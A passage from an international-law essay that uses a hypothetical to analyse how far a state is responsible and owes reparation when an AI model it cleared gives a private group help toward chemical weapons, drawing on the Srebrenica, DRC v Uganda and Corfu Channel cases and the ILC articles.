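Silence therefore proves very little about the law. In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A state that does not know who supplied its enemy is not in a position to react. Country A could fairly say that no precedent requires it to compensate B for a mistaken approval, but not that states have agreed that such approvals are always lawful.

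### How far the comparison reaches

With both chemicals and AI models, the useful product and the dangerous one are often identical. A government cannot tell from a drum of thiodiglycol whether it will become ink or mustard gas, and it often cannot tell from a question about viruses what the user intends. In both fields, the state may learn more after its first decision and can then reverse it. A hosted model is like a chemical delivered in daily instalments, because each day of access gives the state another chance to cut it off.

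A state that hosts a model, such as Country A, can have the company check its records and cut users off. An exporting state has less power in this respect. West Germany, for example, could not enter Samarra without Iraq's permission. A court could therefore reasonably expect more of Country A.

The comparison is weaker for users, because an export licence usually covers a named buyer and a stated purpose. British officials, who granted seven licences for these chemicals to Syria in about eight years, could ask about one company's aluminium business. A popular AI model may have millions of users, and no ministry can examine each one's reasons before they get access. A clearance therefore has to depend mainly on the model and its safeguards, with closer checks only for the most dangerous functions.

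The other major difference is that model weights can be copied. Several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite can make only a limited amount of nerve agent, and a buyer who wants more has to order again, which gives the authorities another chance to notice. Published weights never run out, so revoking permission after publication comes too late to stop people who already have them.

Country A might defend its 28 days by citing the 1980s, when West Germany probably took about nine months after the first American warning to require licences for chemical plants. B could fairly reply that West Germany had to write a new rule, which could not affect the plants already in Iraq, whereas A only had to get a company on its own territory to change a service. Governments have also had four decades since then to learn how a civilian product can end up in a weapons programme.

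## What would a responsible state owe, and could anyone prove the case?

No court has decided what a supplier state owes for exports that contributed to a weapons programme. If a court found that Country A had breached its duty to prevent weapons assistance, the general law of state responsibility would determine the consequences. Country B might win the case but receive no money, because it has to prove more to obtain compensation than to establish a breach.

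### What the rules require

Under Part Two of the International Law Commission's Articles (2001), a state responsible for a wrongful act must end the breach if it is continuing and, if necessary, promise not to repeat it. The state must also make full reparation for the injury through restitution, compensation, satisfaction or a combination of these.

| Consequence | General meaning | For an AI model |
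|---|---|---|
| Cessation | End a continuing breach | Restrict or recall a hosted model that is still helping weapons makers |
| Assurances and guarantees | Promise not to repeat the wrong, sometimes with specific steps | Create a power to restrict models quickly, retest them and make companies keep records |
| Restitution | Restore the earlier situation | Little, because the group keeps what it learned |
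| Compensation | Pay for damage that has a financial value | Medical care, lost income, decontamination and the search for the weapon |
| Satisfaction | Acknowledge the wrong | A formal apology, or a court's declaration that the state failed |

Courts do not order assurances automatically. In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia asked for guarantees that Serbia would not repeat its wrongs, but the ICJ did not think recent events in Serbia justified them. B would do better to point to a specific gap, such as A's lack of any legal power to stop a dangerous model.

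A's reasons for delaying would not change the sum it owed, because reparation does not punish the wrongdoer, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in *Armed Activities* (2022).

### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Serbia breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide but did not have to pay compensation. It was in breach whether or not its best efforts would have stopped the killing, but that question became "directly relevant" once Bosnia asked for compensation.

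The Court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Because Serbia's breach was a failure to prevent genocide, the Court had to be sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Bosnia had not shown that Serbia had enough influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders to avert it. By 13 votes to two, the judges held that a declaration of Serbia's breach was appropriate satisfaction and that compensation was not appropriate.

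This test is hard for claimants to meet. If a state does nothing, nobody finds out what an effort would have achieved, and that uncertainty counts against the claimant.

B's case might be easier to prove than Bosnia's. Engineers can test whether a particular block would have stopped the questions the group asked, whereas it is very hard to know whether a general would have listened to a warning. B would still have to show what the group would have done without the answers. It might have given up, or gone to another model or hired a chemist.

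### A global sum for an uncertain loss

Uganda unlawfully sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) between 1998 and 2003 and occupied the district of Ituri. The Court found Uganda responsible in 2005. The two states could not agree on reparations, so the Court set the amount itself in 2022. It awarded US$325 million, including $225 million for harm to people, according to UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). The DRC had asked for about $11 billion, according to The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022).

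The Court used the same causation formula as in the Srebrenica case, but added that the causal link required may vary with the rule broken and with the nature and extent of the injury. Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, so it had a duty of vigilance over everyone there, including rebels acting on their own account. It therefore had to prove that its failure of vigilance had *not* caused a particular injury in Ituri. Uganda cited the Srebrenica judgment, but the Court rejected the comparison because that case did not involve an occupation. Outside Ituri, the DRC had to prove causation in the usual way.

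The evidence of loss was poor. The DRC claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, relying partly on surveys that compared wartime mortality with normal levels. The Court found that the DRC had not proved Uganda's responsibility for more than 15,000. But it did not require every victim to be named, and said it may exceptionally award a "global sum" within the range the evidence indicates, taking fairness into account.

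That approach is for cases where the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused an injury but does not show its exact extent. It would help B if hospital records left it unclear how many people a nerve agent had injured, but not if the doubt was over whether A's delay had made any difference.

It also would not cover every kind of loss. The DRC claimed $5.7 billion for damage to its economy as a whole, but the Court dismissed the claim because the DRC had not proved causation, according to the case note *The International Court of Justice’s 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*. B would probably face the same problem if it claimed for a fall in tourism after an attack.

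B would want the Ituri rule to apply, because A had authority over the company and a duty to watch for danger. A would answer that the Court had tied the rule to occupation, and that A occupied no territory. A is probably right about the present law, so B should expect to have to prove causation itself.

### If the model raises the chance from 2% to 6%

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a group like the one in B has a 2% chance of making a working weapon without the model and a 6% chance with it. If 100 such groups use the model, six succeed, and two of those would have succeeded anyway. The model accounts for the other four, or about 67% of the successes:

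(6% − 2%) ÷ 6% ≈ 67%

The share would be higher if the model's wrong answers had also ruined the work of a group that would otherwise have succeeded.

This calculation measures the effect of the model, but A is responsible only for its own poor effort. Suppose that a timely block would have had only a three-in-four chance of keeping the group from getting equivalent help, because the group might have found another jailbreak or another model. If A had been diligent, the group's chance of success would have been 3% (three-quarters of the 2% chance without help plus one-quarter of the 6% chance with it). A's failure raised that chance from 3% to 6%, so it accounts for 50% of the group's chance of success.

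If the weapon causes $900 million of damage, the sum A owes depends heavily on how the court reasons.

| How the court reasons | Based on the model's effect (67%) | Based on A's failure (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of the Srebrenica test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full payment if causation is more likely than not | $900 million | Nothing |
| Payment in proportion to the probability | $600 million | $450 million |

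The Court has never said what percentage counts as a "sufficient degree of certainty", but 67% would probably fall short on a strict reading. The 50% figure also narrowly fails a "more likely than not" test.

An international court probably would not use such a formula openly. The DRC argued that Uganda should pay for 45% of all war damage, because that was roughly the share of the country under Ugandan influence. The Court held that this figure had "no basis in law or in fact". A share based on controlled trials would be easier to defend, but the trials are not precise enough yet. The 1.4-fold estimate by Hong and colleagues implies a share of 29%, but their plausible range implies anything from no contribution to 62%. Their participants were also not trying to make a weapon.

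A court might reach a similar result less explicitly. The judges in the Uganda case noted that other bodies handling mass claims had accepted weaker proof of loss and reduced their awards to reflect the uncertainty. This resembles proportional payment, although those bodies were mainly uncertain about the size of the loss.

Direct evidence would help B much more than a percentage. If the group had failed at the same step for a month and solved it on the day the model explained the fault, the court could rely on what happened to this group instead of an average.

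B would also have to show that the harm was not too remote, because a group of criminals, rather than A, made the weapon. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that it is hard to treat the exploitation of well-known weaknesses in AI as an unforeseeable event that breaks the causal chain. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break it. Marques writes about states that use AI in their own cyber operations, but the argument seems to fit a duty to prevent even better, since A was supposed to guard against misuse by other people.

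### When several states or models contributed

Suppose the group used A's model and a second one hosted in Country D, and either alone would have raised its chance to 6%. A and D can each argue that blocking their own model would have changed nothing. If the court accepts both arguments, B gets nothing, even though the models together tripled the risk.

The law does not require that result. Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may claim against each of them but cannot recover more than its loss. The states can then settle the shares between themselves. Article 47 fits this case imperfectly, because A and D failed separately. In *Armed Activities*, however, the International Court of Justice said that a state is not excused from paying just because the harm had several causes. One contributor may have to pay for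 everything, as Albania did for mines that someone else had laid, or the court may divide the loss.

The judgment gives little guidance on which approach to use. If A's model solved one step and D's model another, dividing the loss seems fair. If either model alone would have been enough, making each state liable for the whole loss and letting them recover from each other would protect B better.

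An absent state can also block a case. Suppose that Country C's government, not a private group, had made the weapon with A's model. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case about looted gold, the ICJ will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that is not before it. To find that A failed to prevent C's breach, the Court might first have to find that C committed one. Longobardo (2025), in *The Monetary Gold Principle and States’ Obligations Triggered by a Serious Risks*, examines this problem for duties to prevent atrocities by another state. B avoids the problem in the original scenario because the group was private.

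### Who may complain?

Under Article 42, B can complain as an *injured state* because A's failure specially affected it. The article also treats every party to a treaty as injured if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, but one mishandled AI model would hardly change every other party's position so radically.

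Article 48 lets a state complain even if it suffered no harm, if the breached obligation protects an interest shared by a group of states it belongs to. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, in West Africa, was not specially affected, unlike neighbouring Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees. The ICJ rejected the objection in 2022 because all parties to the convention share an interest in seeing it obeyed.

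By analogy, any party to the biological or chemical weapons convention could probably complain about A, because both treaties exist to protect everyone from these weapons. No court has ruled on whether a party could do so. Such a state could ask A to stop the breach, give assurances that it would not happen again and compensate the victims, but it could not claim money for itself. A complaint from another state would be useful if B depended on A for trade or defence and preferred to stay silent.

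### Where could B take its case?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no court and no inspectors. Under Article V, the parties consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence, and the other parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

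Russia invoked both articles in 2022, making allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied the allegations. That November, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives B more options. Under Article IX, B could ask for clarification through the convention's Executive Council, and A would have to answer within ten days. B could also request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in A. That wording is broad enough to cover a data centre, but the inspectors are trained and equipped to find chemicals. No party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The parties can also restrict the rights of a state that breaks the rules, as they did in 2021 when they suspended Syria's right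 to vote. None of these procedures would award B compensation.

B would need a court or an arbitral tribunal to make a binding award, and A would have to consent. The Genocide Convention contains advance consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction, which is why Bosnia and The Gambia could sue. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no such clause, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows disputes to go to the Court only if both states agree. Some states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general, as Uganda and the DRC had. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. A claim against either over an AI model would therefore probably reach the Court only if that state agreed.

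If no court was available, B could use countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation it owed to A. It would first have to ask A to comply and offer to negotiate, and its countermeasures would have to be proportionate and peaceful. B would act on its own view of the facts, and if A had not committed a breach, B would itself be violating international law.

### Who holds the evidence?

B can examine what its police find, but A and the company hold most of the rest.

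| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Test records and internal memos | A | Whether A took care, and what it knew |
| Records of the group's conversations | The company | What help the group received, and when |
| The model as it was in June | The company | What it could do, and whether a block would have worked |
| Computers, notes and laboratory equipment | B, if it seized them | How far the group got, and what it learned elsewhere |

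The claimant normally has to prove the facts it relies on. According to the *Armed Activities* judgment, courts should apply this rule flexibly where the other side is better placed to establish certain facts. B could also use indirect evidence, as Britain did in the *Corfu Channel* case. But the Court will not presume that missing evidence would have supported the party that wants it, so A's silence alone would not prove that its tests were careless.

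The Srebrenica judgment shows how much withheld evidence can hurt a claimant's case. Serbia withheld papers of its defence council, and the majority did not demand them. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented. According to a summary by the International Court of Justice, he thought the Court should have asked for the papers and, after Serbia's refusal, accepted indirect evidence more readily. The Court had shown similar restraint in the Corfu Channel case, when Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

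The ICJ prefers evidence recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it gives particular attention to reliable statements that harm the side making them. The researchers' June report would therefore be stronger evidence than a demonstration B commissioned for the trial. An objection written by a member of A's own staff before the clearance would be stronger still.

Records may also disappear. If the company deletes conversations after 60 days, the last of the group's questions would be gone by early September, a month before B learned that the group existed. The company may have replaced the model several times by then. If the weights were public, B could test a copy itself, but no central record would exist of what the group had asked.

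Some of the best evidence would be dangerous to publish. To prove uplift, B might need to show the court exactly how the model corrected a failed nerve-agent synthesis, and a public hearing would give everyone the same correction. The ICJ can hold closed hearings and appoint its own experts, who could run the model in a secure laboratory and report only whether it gave serious help, whether that help was available elsewhere and whether a simple block would have stopped it. The judges and the losing state would have to trust conclusions they could not fully check, but this seems better than publishing the instructions or dropping the case.

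### Compensation without a breach

Some rules help victims even when the state did nothing wrong. In 2006, the International Law Commission adopted principles on sharing the losses from hazardous activities that harm people across a border. Under these principles, a state *should* make sure victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or similar security. Industry funds can add to this, and the state should provide more money if the total is not enough.

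If the principles were applied to AI, the developer and its insurer would pay first, and A would owe money only if it had agreed to cover any shortfall. But the principles are not binding, and the Commission had in mind activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant that leaks into a river. A model's answer reaches another country as information, and someone else has to turn it into a weapon, so governments would have to choose to extend the principles to AI.

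The 1972 convention on space objects goes further by making the launching state itself absolutely liable. States that launch an object together are each liable for the whole loss. A treaty that copied this for AI would have to define the equivalent of a launch, because the developer, the servers and the government that cleared the model may be in three different countries.

Even this absolute liability covers only damage that the space object *caused*. Canada could collect pieces of the fallen Soviet satellite as evidence, but B cannot identify a model's contribution from the remains of a weapon. If B did not have to prove fault, it could avoid arguing about A's testing, but it would still have to argue about the 2% and the 6%. A compensation fund could avoid that argument by paying a fixed part of the loss whenever records showed that a model had given a weapons maker serious help.

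### What Country B could recover

A's clearest failure may have come too late to cause B's loss. It began on 24 June, when A confirmed the danger. If the group received the decisive answer on 22 June, B would have to rely on its weaker complaint, that A should have sought a temporary block between 10 and 20 June. If the answer came on 30 June, B could connect its loss to the clearer failure.

The amount owed would depend on what the group did next. If it released a nerve agent, B could claim for deaths, injuries and decontamination, and the court could estimate a global sum for losses B could not fully document. If police found the weapon before anyone used it, B could claim mainly for the search and the clean-up. If the group never got beyond asking questions, B's financial loss would be small.

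If A accepted a court's jurisdiction, B would have a realistic chance of winning a declaration that A had failed in its duty. Compensation would depend largely on the company's records. In October, B should therefore first ask A to have the company preserve the group's conversations and a copy of the model as it was in June.
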